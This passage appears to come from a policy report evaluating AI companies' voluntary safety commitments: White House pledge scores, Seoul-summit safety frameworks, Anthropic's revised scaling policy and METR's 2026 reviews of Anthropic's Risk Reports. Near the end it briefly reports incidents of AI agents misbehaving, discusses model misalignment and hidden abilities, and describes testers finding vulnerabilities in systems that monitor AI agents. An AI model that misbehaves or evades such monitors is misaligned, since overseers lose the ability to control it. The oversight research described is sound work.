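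Anyone can check most of the sixth promise by looking for the report. The second promise is much harder to check because it commits companies only to work toward sharing information. Its one definite requirement is to set up or join a forum that "can facilitate" the exchange of information about threats, so a company that joined one and shared nothing for years would arguably have kept the promise. A checkable version might require a developer to notify a named agency within ten days if a test shows that its model can help someone build a weapon.

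In the seventh commitment, companies promise to "prioritize" research on societal risks, but the text doesn't say over what. An auditor would need to know how much a company spends on this research, how much it spends on everything else, and what share counts as priority. Bengio and colleagues proposed a specific share, one-third of research budgets, which an auditor could check.

### How 16 companies scored

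*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on the wording of the commitments. The scores covered what the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company got a point if its own documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and zero if the documents were inadequate or the researchers found none. News reports and leaks did not count. Where an indicator concerned a particular model, the researchers looked at the company's flagship.

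Two of the researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%. About half of the final scores were ones, so two people guessing in those proportions would agree about half the time. The actual agreement was roughly midway between that level and perfect agreement. The team settled the other 117 scores by discussion. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the wording of the promises. They also gave companies credit for a constructive step even if their other behaviour worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

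OpenAI scored highest. The table compares its points on each promise with the average for all 16 companies, calculated from the individual scores in the longer version by Wang and colleagues.

| Promise | OpenAI's points | Average, all companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Red-teaming | 3 of 3 | 35% |
| 2. Sharing information | 4 of 4 | 53% |
| 3. Security of model weights | 2 of 3 | 17% |
| 4. Rewards for outside reports | 2 of 2 | 34% |
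| 5. Marking AI-made audio and images | 4 of 4 | 92% |
| 6. Public reporting | 5 of 7 | 64% |
| 7. Research on societal risks | 3 of 4 | 55% |
| 8. Society's greatest challenges | 2 of 3 | 35% |

OpenAI's total is

3 + 4 + 2 + 2 + 4 + 5 + 3 + 2 = 25

and 25/30 = 83.3%. It lost a point on model weights because the researchers found no evidence of a programme to detect insider threats. It lost two on reporting because it had not described its flagship's limitations fully or listed appropriate uses. The last two points went on an empowered trust and safety team and on helping citizens understand AI, which no company managed. Every indicator counts equally, so public reporting makes up 7/30 of the total and the security of model weights only 3/30. A company with thorough documentation and poor locks could still do well.

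Anthropic came second with 80.0%, followed by Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was 53.3% in the results of the published version, which appeared in the proceedings of a conference on AI, ethics and society in October 2025. Its abstract has 54%, and other versions have 52% or 53%.

The high average for marking content is misleading. Eight of the companies made no audio or image models, and the researchers gave them all four points automatically. The low average for model weights comes from five companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft got two points each, Amazon and Google got one each, and the other 11 got none:

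(2 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1)/(16 × 3) = 8/48 ≈ 17%

Elsewhere the paper gives 22.9%, which includes three automatic points for Palantir on the grounds that it does not develop frontier models.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, averaged 74.4%, while the other companies averaged 40.7%. Part of this gap comes from the scoring method, because membership was the main evidence for two indicators on sharing information. But those two points out of 30 are worth only 6.7 percentage points, a fifth of the gap.

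### Disclosure and conduct

The study measures what companies tell the public about their practices, not what they actually do. A company that protects its model weights well but doesn't disclose it gets a zero, as does a company that leaves them unprotected.

Wang and colleagues accept that companies may have kept promises without publishing evidence, and that too much openness about security could weaken it. They still think it fair to judge companies on their disclosures, because the companies made the pledge in public and say they support transparency. They also note that at least one company met each of the three indicators on model weights, so a company can evidently publish something about its security without compromising it.

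The researchers write that only the sixth promise committed companies to publishing anything, but the first also commits them to "publicly disclosing their red-teaming and safety procedures", which strengthens the researchers' case. Those two promises account for 10 of the 30 indicators. A zero on one of these ten is evidence of a broken promise, if the model was powerful enough for the promise to apply, while a zero on any of the other twenty shows only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Companies did somewhat better where they had promised to publish, averaging 56% on those ten indicators and about 46% on the rest, excluding the automatic points.

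Some of the missing evidence appeared a few weeks after the cut-off. In December 2024, the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, asked signatories what they had done about each promise in the White House commitments and in the AI Elections Accord, a pledge against deceptive election content that 27 companies eventually signed. *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the Center's published analysis, rates only the accord. Twelve of the 27 companies replied. Over three opportunities to report, including a senator's letter, companies addressed an average of 66.4% of the accord's eight promises, and the Center took their claims at face value.

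The Center also published the companies' emails, some of which address the White House promises. Schrantz (2025), replying for Amazon, described red-teaming, industry partnerships and watermarks in general terms. Microsoft wrote only about the elections accord. Google, Inflection, OpenAI and Palantir went through all eight White House promises, but some of their answers had little substance. Under information sharing, Google listed that it had signed another set of voluntary commitments. Palantir explained that developing foundation models was not a core part of its business, so it had little to report on protecting model weights.

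Inflection's answers are the most useful for interpreting the scores. In an email on 16 January 2025, the company wrote that it encrypts its model weights and lets only authorised staff handle them, after extra background checks. The study had given it zero out of three for weight security. If Inflection had published the same statement a month earlier, it might have earned two points and raised its total from 37% to 43% without changing its practices. It also told the Center that it had no formal watermarking system, yet the study gave it full marks on the watermarking commitment because its flagship made no audio or images.

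The Brennan Center did not inspect Inflection's servers, so the email is only a claim. Findings also depend on how the evidence is gathered. *MIT Technology Review* questioned the first seven signatories in 2024 and found some progress on cybersecurity and insider threats, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Wang and colleagues looked for public documents instead and found less evidence on that promise than on any other.

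A high score can also mislead. The study gave OpenAI 3 out of 3 for red-teaming, but Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the pledge, cites a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o through in one week. A whistleblower told the *Post*, "We basically failed at the process." Both findings can be true, because the study excluded press reports by design and relied mainly on OpenAI's published report about a later model, o1. The score therefore depends mainly on OpenAI's own account of how it tests its models.

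Even the public record can be ambiguous. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies, told Transformer that OpenAI's bug bounty excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI the point for including them, citing a 2023 OpenAI document, so a later policy change does not obviously explain the disagreement. Stein-Perlman also thought the promise was so loose that "even a bug bounty that excludes many issues with models arguably complies".

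Checking a company's conduct requires someone to look inside the company. An outside assessor could compare the list of people who can reach the model weights with their job descriptions, or try to copy the weights using an ordinary employee's account. The assessor could then publish whether the company passed and keep the details secret, which would answer the objection that disclosure helps thieves. Wang and colleagues ask for less. They want precise commitments that suit each company's role, and regular public reports on what the company did about each one. They recommend as a model an existing Anthropic web page that matched the company's commitments to its actions, but add that such a page does not prove the actions were sufficient.

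### What began after the pledge

A company could keep a commitment by continuing work it had begun before signing. Palantir cited a bug bounty programme that dates from 2019, and Google traced its work on responsible AI back to 2014. OpenAI listed a grant programme on democratic input to AI, announced in May 2023, two months before it signed.

Other practices in OpenAI's reply are newer. OpenAI dates its framework for judging whether models are safe to release to December 2023, its seat on the steering committee of an industry standard for labelling content to May 2024, and its testing agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, a government body within NIST, to August 2024. It also describes a working group at the Frontier Model Forum through which AI labs would confidentially warn each other about dangerous abilities in their models. OpenAI says it started this group "after making the voluntary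 commitments". Of the practices OpenAI lists, the group is the most plausible effect of the pledge, because it closely matches the second promise and a company gains little from such a system unless its rivals join too.

None of these dates shows that the pledge was the cause. Between July 2023 and the end of 2024, the same companies also faced a presidential executive order on AI, an international summit in Seoul and an election year in which they had promised to label synthetic media. Any of these could have led OpenAI to work on content labels. FedScoop also found it unclear whether companies had acted only because of the pledge, and Prem Trivedi of the think tank New America told the outlet that the promises were not "game-changing commitments".

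The scoring study cannot show whether the pledge changed companies' behavior, because it has no scores from before the pledge or for companies that did not sign. Its automated search covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, so a practice that began that spring, before the pledge, could earn a point. One result suggests that companies' earlier practices mattered more than signing. The July signatories averaged 69.0% and the September signatories 44.6%, although they signed only two months apart and both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fit the commitments better.

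A stronger study would apply the same 30 indicators to documents from June 2023 and from a later date, and would include developers that never signed. One candidate is Elon Musk's xAI, which was not publicly identified as a signatory. If signatories improved faster than the others, especially on promises with no commercial benefit, that would be evidence that the pledge helped. Even this comparison would not be conclusive, because companies already planning improvements may have been more willing to sign.

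### After the change of administration

Between Donald Trump's election in November 2024 and his inauguration, FedScoop asked all 16 companies whether they would stand by their promises. Inflection and Scale AI said yes, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce sent general statements about working with governments or building trustworthy AI. IBM used its statement to oppose mandatory third-party audits. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, and FedScoop reported no answer from the other seven.

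The commitments outlasted Biden's executive order on AI because the companies had made them in their own names. On 28 January 2025, eight days after the inauguration, Schrantz wrote that Amazon continued to invest in safety and security "in line with those commitments". Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals had told FedScoop that companies were unlikely to stop investing in many of these areas, even if the pledge went away. Trivedi expected the companies to face less pressure to explain publicly what they were doing.

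The commitments have no fixed end date. They were meant to last until regulation replaced them, but the text does not specify whether a state or foreign law would count, or who would decide. A company could therefore drop a commitment without announcing it, and outsiders would probably notice only if the company had been publishing evidence of compliance.

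## The Seoul commitments and the safety frameworks companies wrote

On 21 May 2024, ten months after the first White House pledge, 16 AI developers made a new set of promises at a summit in Seoul. Nine of them had already signed the White House commitments. The other seven were Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral AI from France, Zhipu AI from China, and Elon Musk's xAI.

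In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies reaffirmed the White House practices almost item by item, from red-teaming to work on the world's greatest challenges. Each company also made a new promise to publish a safety framework, meaning a policy on how it will handle severe risks from its frontier models, before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

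Each framework was to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable unless the company reduced it, and to explain how the company chose them. The company would also describe its safeguards and what it would do if a model reached a threshold anyway. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The White House commitments contained no similar promise, so a company could still release a dangerous model after testing it and publishing the results.

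Most developers turned the promise into capability thresholds, which are stated levels of dangerous ability. Under the resulting if-then commitments, a developer whose model reaches a threshold will either have named safeguards in place or stop work.

The companies kept a lot of freedom. They choose their own thresholds, with advice from governments "as appropriate", and can withhold sensitive commercial information if publishing it would do them disproportionate harm. They must explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing risks. But a company that changes its approach must publish the change and its reasons, which some later revisions seem not to have done.

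### Who published a framework

Four more companies had joined by February 2025: 01.AI and MiniMax from China, the American start-up Magic, and Nvidia. On 7 February, three days before the summit in Paris, MLex (2025) reported that the number of Chinese signatories was growing. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counts 12 companies with a published framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

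In March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six signatories that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Stelling and colleagues later listed the same six. IBM had summarised the governance practices it already followed. The commitments include no penalty for missing the deadline.

Anthropic published the first of the 12 frameworks in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had theirs before the companies met in Seoul, so the summit did not prompt all of them. The deadline probably mattered for some of the others. Meta published its framework on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit, and xAI released a draft the same month. This timing is fairly good evidence that the commitments changed what companies write.

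In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed their own set of AI safety commitments through an industry body, the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, red-team their models, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about how they manage safety. These promises are close to those on the White House list. The companies did not promise to publish thresholds or to hold back a model that crossed one, so outsiders have less to check. Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments, and Stelling and colleagues found no framework from either.

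### An if-then commitment, step by step

Anthropic said in November 2026 that it had met one of the thresholds in its own framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Version 3.4 of the policy (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version on 2 December.

The risk in this case is that AI takes over so much of AI research that progress speeds up sharply. Other dangers, such as AI helping people build weapons, could then develop faster than anyone can prepare for them.

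Anthropic counts the threshold as met in either of two situations. Its models might be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. Or AI progress might run at double its earlier rate, plausibly because of automated research, in a way that looks likely to accelerate further. Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. Suppose that in a normal year computing power and better algorithms each improve models by a factor of three. A normal year then brings a gain of

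3 × 3 = 9

and a year at double the rate brings

9 × 9 = 81

Making every researcher twice as productive would not necessarily achieve that.

No single test can settle whether this has happened. Anthropic has to estimate how fast its models would have improved without AI's help, which nobody can observe. It reworded the definition in April 2026 and again in July, and under the July wording the threshold is still unmet if AI only makes up for a slowdown that has other causes. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build. In a document dated one day earlier, Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Acting on expectations gives the company more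 time to prepare, but outsiders can hardly check them.

For this threshold, Anthropic plans several safeguards regardless of what its rivals do. It will pursue unconventional security research, keep central logs of all critical AI development, and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or the models. It will also test its models for harmful tendencies, and get better at breaking its own safeguards than the outsiders in its bug bounties. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists an automated system for breaking its biological weapons filters as complete on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. But the company describes the goals in its roadmap as "not hard commitments".

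Anthropic recommends a much higher standard for the industry as a whole, but does not promise to meet it unilaterally. Under this standard, a developer should make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe, that the developer's own chief executive could not either, and that the model is unlikely to cause one by itself.

Anthropic's experts draft a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the report is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk that rivals already create, the board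 and the trust must also approve the report.

Suppose Anthropic has a model past the threshold but cannot show that its security would stop a state-backed thief. It has promised to delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build such a model. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make a strong case for safety, it has promised to delay until its safeguards match theirs. Neither promise applies if even one careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic could still pause, and says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. If it goes ahead, it has to explain in its Risk Report why it thinks the benefits justify the risk.

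This is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, whose promise not to develop or deploy makes no exception for what competitors do. A company could reply that the Seoul text lets it define thresholds using "other relevant risk factors", and that competitors' behaviour is one of them. If so, the strength of the strongest promise made in Seoul depends on how each company defines its thresholds.

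### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's original, stricter policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, and the company wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic removed the commitment in version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund call this version the policy's most significant update yet in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

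The old policy had some effect on what the company did. Anthropic (2026) reports that it developed increasingly accurate classifiers to comply with the third safety level, and that it activated that level's safeguards in May 2025. The classifiers are filters that check both what users ask and what the model answers, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, note that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

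Anthropic's main reason for the change is competition. It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue with weak safeguards, the least careful companies will set the pace of development, and the one that paused will no longer be able to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet.

The thresholds were also harder to apply than Anthropic had expected. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not show that the risk is high. A laboratory trial with real participants would be better evidence, but by the time one finishes, more powerful models are available. Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution, but found that its uncertainty made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act.

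Anthropic might also have been unable to reach its higher safety levels alone. On its scale for the security of model weights, the research organisation RAND considers the level designed to stop the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have defined its higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But he accepted that readers could easily have thought the company had committed to pausing even if others did not, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post objected that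 employees had never described the policy as conditional on what other companies did. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments", though he preferred that it do so openly now rather than silently later.

The argument from competition has some force, since one company pausing alone might achieve little. But a promise to pause is most useful when a company has the most to lose by pausing, which is when a rival is close behind. Anthropic's current policy lets it continue in many of those cases.

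Anthropic had loosened the policy in smaller ways before. In its first year it finished one round of evaluations three days late, then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, saying the shorter interval led to rushed testing. In May 2025, the month it activated the third safety level, it narrowed that level's security standard to no longer require protecting the model weights against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that terrorists were more likely to get help by tricking the public version. Both reasons are plausible, but a standard puts less pressure on a company than it appears to if the company can change it shortly before having to meet it.

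### How twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues, at the nonprofit SaferAI, gave each of the 12 companies a score from 0% to 100% on each of their 65 criteria, which makes

12 × 65 = 780 scores

A company got 0% for a practice its framework did not mention, 25% for limited information, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and higher scores for more detail. Commitments worded as "we may consider" scored lower than those worded as "we will". One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more checked the results for consistency.

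Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%, followed by G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. Microsoft and Amazon each got 18%, xAI and Nvidia each got 16%, Magic got 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The table's last column shows what a company would score if it copied the best practice found on each criterion.

| Dimension | Median | Best company | Best practices combined |
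| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk identification | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

The four dimensions count equally, so the combined score is

(47 + 39 + 54 + 75)/4 ≈ 54%

Reaching 54% may not be easy for any company. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from a company outside the five that the researchers treat as being at the frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). Companies without a frontier model may be able to promise more because they are less likely to have to act on their promises.

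### Unknown risks and missing probabilities

Companies scored lowest on looking for risks that nobody has listed yet. Nine of the 12 scored zero, and none scored more than 10%. Most frameworks cover two to four known dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. An early version of OpenAI's framework included a workstream for finding new categories of risk, but Stelling and colleagues found no equivalent in the later version.

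OpenAI has also narrowed its list of known risks. In April 2025, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer considered mass manipulation and disinformation a critical risk. OpenAI's published criteria require the risks it tracks to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible, but the company does not explain which of these criteria the excluded risks fail to meet.

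Some companies define their risk tolerance by the harm they want to prevent, without stating what probability of it they would accept. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI names more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or attacks on critical infrastructure. Neither definition limits risk, because neither includes a probability. xAI's wording would fit both a one in ten and a one in a million annual chance of such harm, although the first is 100,000 times as high.

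Safeguards have the same problem. No company states a measurable standard for its protections against misuse, such as a maximum share of attacks that may get past its filters. Safeguards against loss of control are weaker still, with a median score of 6%. For these, companies mostly describe research they intend to do.

### Room for discretion

Many of the important promises leave the final decision to the company's leaders. xAI writes that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risk is "material and unjustifiable". OpenAI's leaders can accept whatever risk remains after safeguards, although its board can reverse their decision. This discretion can be sensible when nobody knows which safeguards will work, but it also means that outsiders cannot predict from the framework what the company will do.

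None of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Seven scored zero on internal audit. Only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in detail, but it was unclear whether the officer makes risk decisions or challenges them.

### Clauses that depend on competitors

Other companies' promises also depend on their rivals, as Anthropic's do. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model that does what a competitor's model already does might not count. Google DeepMind compares its models with "widely available" ones. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that this does not increase overall risk.

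One reason for such clauses is that strict limits on a careful company may not reduce danger if customers move to a less careful one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage when its competitors use weaker safeguards.

The trouble is that each company is part of the background against which the others measure themselves. Suppose every company allows itself to release a model if it adds no more than a tenth to the risk that existing models already pose. After eight releases, the risk is

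1.1⁸ ≈ 2.1

times what it was at the start. It has more than doubled, and every company has kept its rule. OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not increase would prevent this if the company applied it strictly, but someone would have to measure overall risk. A fixed limit that applied to all developers would avoid the problem, which is one argument for having governments set it.

### Revisions without reasons

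Google DeepMind and xAI both revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them, and both lost points. xAI's February 2025 draft committed the company to external red-team tests of its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in an emergency. By August, xAI had dropped the commitment to external tests and wrote only that it "may notify" the authorities.

The draft also contained specific capability thresholds, which xAI removed from the final version. In July, between the draft and the final version, xAI released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded the draft's thresholds. The removal needs an explanation, though the order of events does not prove that xAI removed the thresholds because of Grok 4.

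Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework had a threshold for AI that substantially accelerates AI research, and gave double the 2020–2024 rate as an example. Version 3.0 replaced that example with a comparison to "historical rates". The company also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", and added a provision that lets it justify a release by comparing the added risk with the risk from competitors' models.

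Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. They acknowledge that a company might simplify its public text while improving its internal practice, or might have learned that an old threshold was badly chosen. The Seoul commitments were meant to settle such doubts by requiring companies to explain their reasons publicly. Anthropic weakened a more important promise but explained why at length, so critics could at least dispute its reasons.

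### What the scores can and cannot tell

This study, like the scoring of the White House commitments, measures what companies wrote, and their conduct may be better or worse than their documents suggest. For instance, xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish them. Only someone with access to the company can find most such gaps, and the outside reviews that began to appear in 2026 are meant to do so.

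The scores also do not measure whether a promise is adequate. A company can earn points for defining a threshold even if it sets the threshold so high that no model reaches it in time. The rankings depend on the choice of criteria too. Meta finished one point ahead of Google DeepMind, but AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also considers research and other conduct, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI based its criteria on the framework by Campos and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the study. SaferAI had also helped G42 write the framework that came third.

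A common defence of the companies is that frontier risk management is young, and that rigid rules would lock in bad methods. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a field without decades of experience. This defence is more convincing for risk analysis than for governance. In risk analysis, even the best practices combined would score only 39%, probably because some of the necessary methods do not exist yet. In governance, the best practices combined would score 75%, but the median score is 20%. Banks have long had risk officers, internal auditors and board risk committees, and an AI developer could appoint them without any scientific breakthrough.

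Flexibility is useful to a company that is still learning. Anthropic, for example, had good reason to change a rule after its evaluations were rushed. Flexibility is less suitable when regulators enforce the frameworks, as they have begun to do in the European Union and California. The researchers conclude that the current frameworks suit experimentation better than accountability.

### Which scores are out of date

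Anthropic's 34% applies to version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, and version 3 changed several things the study scored. The company received 50% for its commitment to stop work if safeguards fell short, and would probably get less now. But Anthropic now promises that outside reviewers of its Risk Reports may publish their concerns freely as long as they protect confidential information, which is close to the promise on which all 12 companies scored zero. It is hard to guess whether its total would rise or fall, and with OpenAI only one point behind, its first place is uncertain. The combined score of 54% also needs recalculating, since it drew partly on Anthropic's old text.

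OpenAI's 33% is less clearly out of date. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets Californian and European law, but said its existing Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* names the NIST framework and ISO 42001 among the standards that informed the company's approach, which is a modest success for those voluntary standards.

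## Outside reviews of company safety frameworks in 2026

Scoring a framework shows what a company has promised. Checking whether the company keeps those promises is harder, because someone has to see its internal evidence when a model comes close to a threshold. METR saw such evidence at Anthropic in 2026, when it reviewed parts of the company's February and August Risk Reports.

### The February report

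Anthropic concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. In a review of 8 May, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but judged the evidence for it inadequate. That evidence included an internal survey on how staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

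Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. It agreed because of evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked partial automation, in which AI could greatly speed up research while people still did some of the work. By the autumn, partial automation was the main question.

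METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, so it published one review of the original and another that accounted for the expected changes. This is some evidence that an outside review can change what a company discloses.

### Just under a factor of two

Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research can be met in several ways, one of which is a doubling of the rate of progress. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the 186-page report, says that the company's best tests of research tasks could no longer measure how close the company was to the threshold, because its models had reached the top of the scale.

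In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version as well, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

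The public sentence was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But nobody can measure research progress that precisely, and many readers would have taken "not yet" to mean that Anthropic was still some way below 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

METR then made its own estimate. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

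The result depends on the method. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR judged overall that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

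METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the rate rose from 1 to 1.9, AI's share of the increase would be

0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.7

and AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7. A company that wanted to stay below the threshold could argue from the lower number, while a cautious one could argue from the higher.

### What followed from meeting the threshold

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on 5 November, the same day as the estimate. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further, writing that from her reading of the report and the policy, the threshold "has already been crossed" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*,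 2026).

Five days later, Anthropic said in its securities filing that the threshold had been met, based on expected progress. If METR's suspicion about the July models is right, the statement came almost four months late. The timing suggests that METR's review may have influenced Anthropic, but a company about to sell shares also has legal reasons to disclose such information.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the statement changed what Anthropic does. The company had already planned the safeguards that its policy links to this threshold, and its conditional promises to delay do not oblige it to stop work. Its firmest duty is to justify its decision in the next Risk Report if it goes ahead with inadequate safeguards. That report is due by mid-February 2027 under the policy's six-month limit.

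A clearer change in conduct came earlier, after a series of incidents in which AI agents misbehaved. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that they had slowed down reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, to improve safety. Cotra's September essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), mentions these slowdowns, so they came well before Anthropic said it had met the threshold. The companies were reacting to things that had already gone wrong, whereas if-then commitments are supposed to make them act beforehand.

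### The misalignment review

METR also reviewed the August report's conclusions about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic had raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports this estimate by claiming that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent most of the remaining catastrophic harm. Claude, Anthropic's own model, also reviewed the assessment in the report, though a misaligned model would be a poor judge of its own alignment.

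Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

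That makes the reassurance temporary, because it weakens with each more capable model. Suppose that at the old pace, models would have needed another 24 months to become dangerous in this way. At 1.9 times the pace, they would need

24/1.9 ≈ 13 months

and Anthropic would have to develop convincing safeguards in about half the time.

Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led them to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR's *Updates* support the general concern. They describe two exercises, one at Anthropic in March and one at OpenAI in October, in which outside testers spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor AI agents inside the company. The testers found new vulnerabilities both times. A reader of either company's framework could have learned that the company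 monitors its agents, but not how well the monitoring works.

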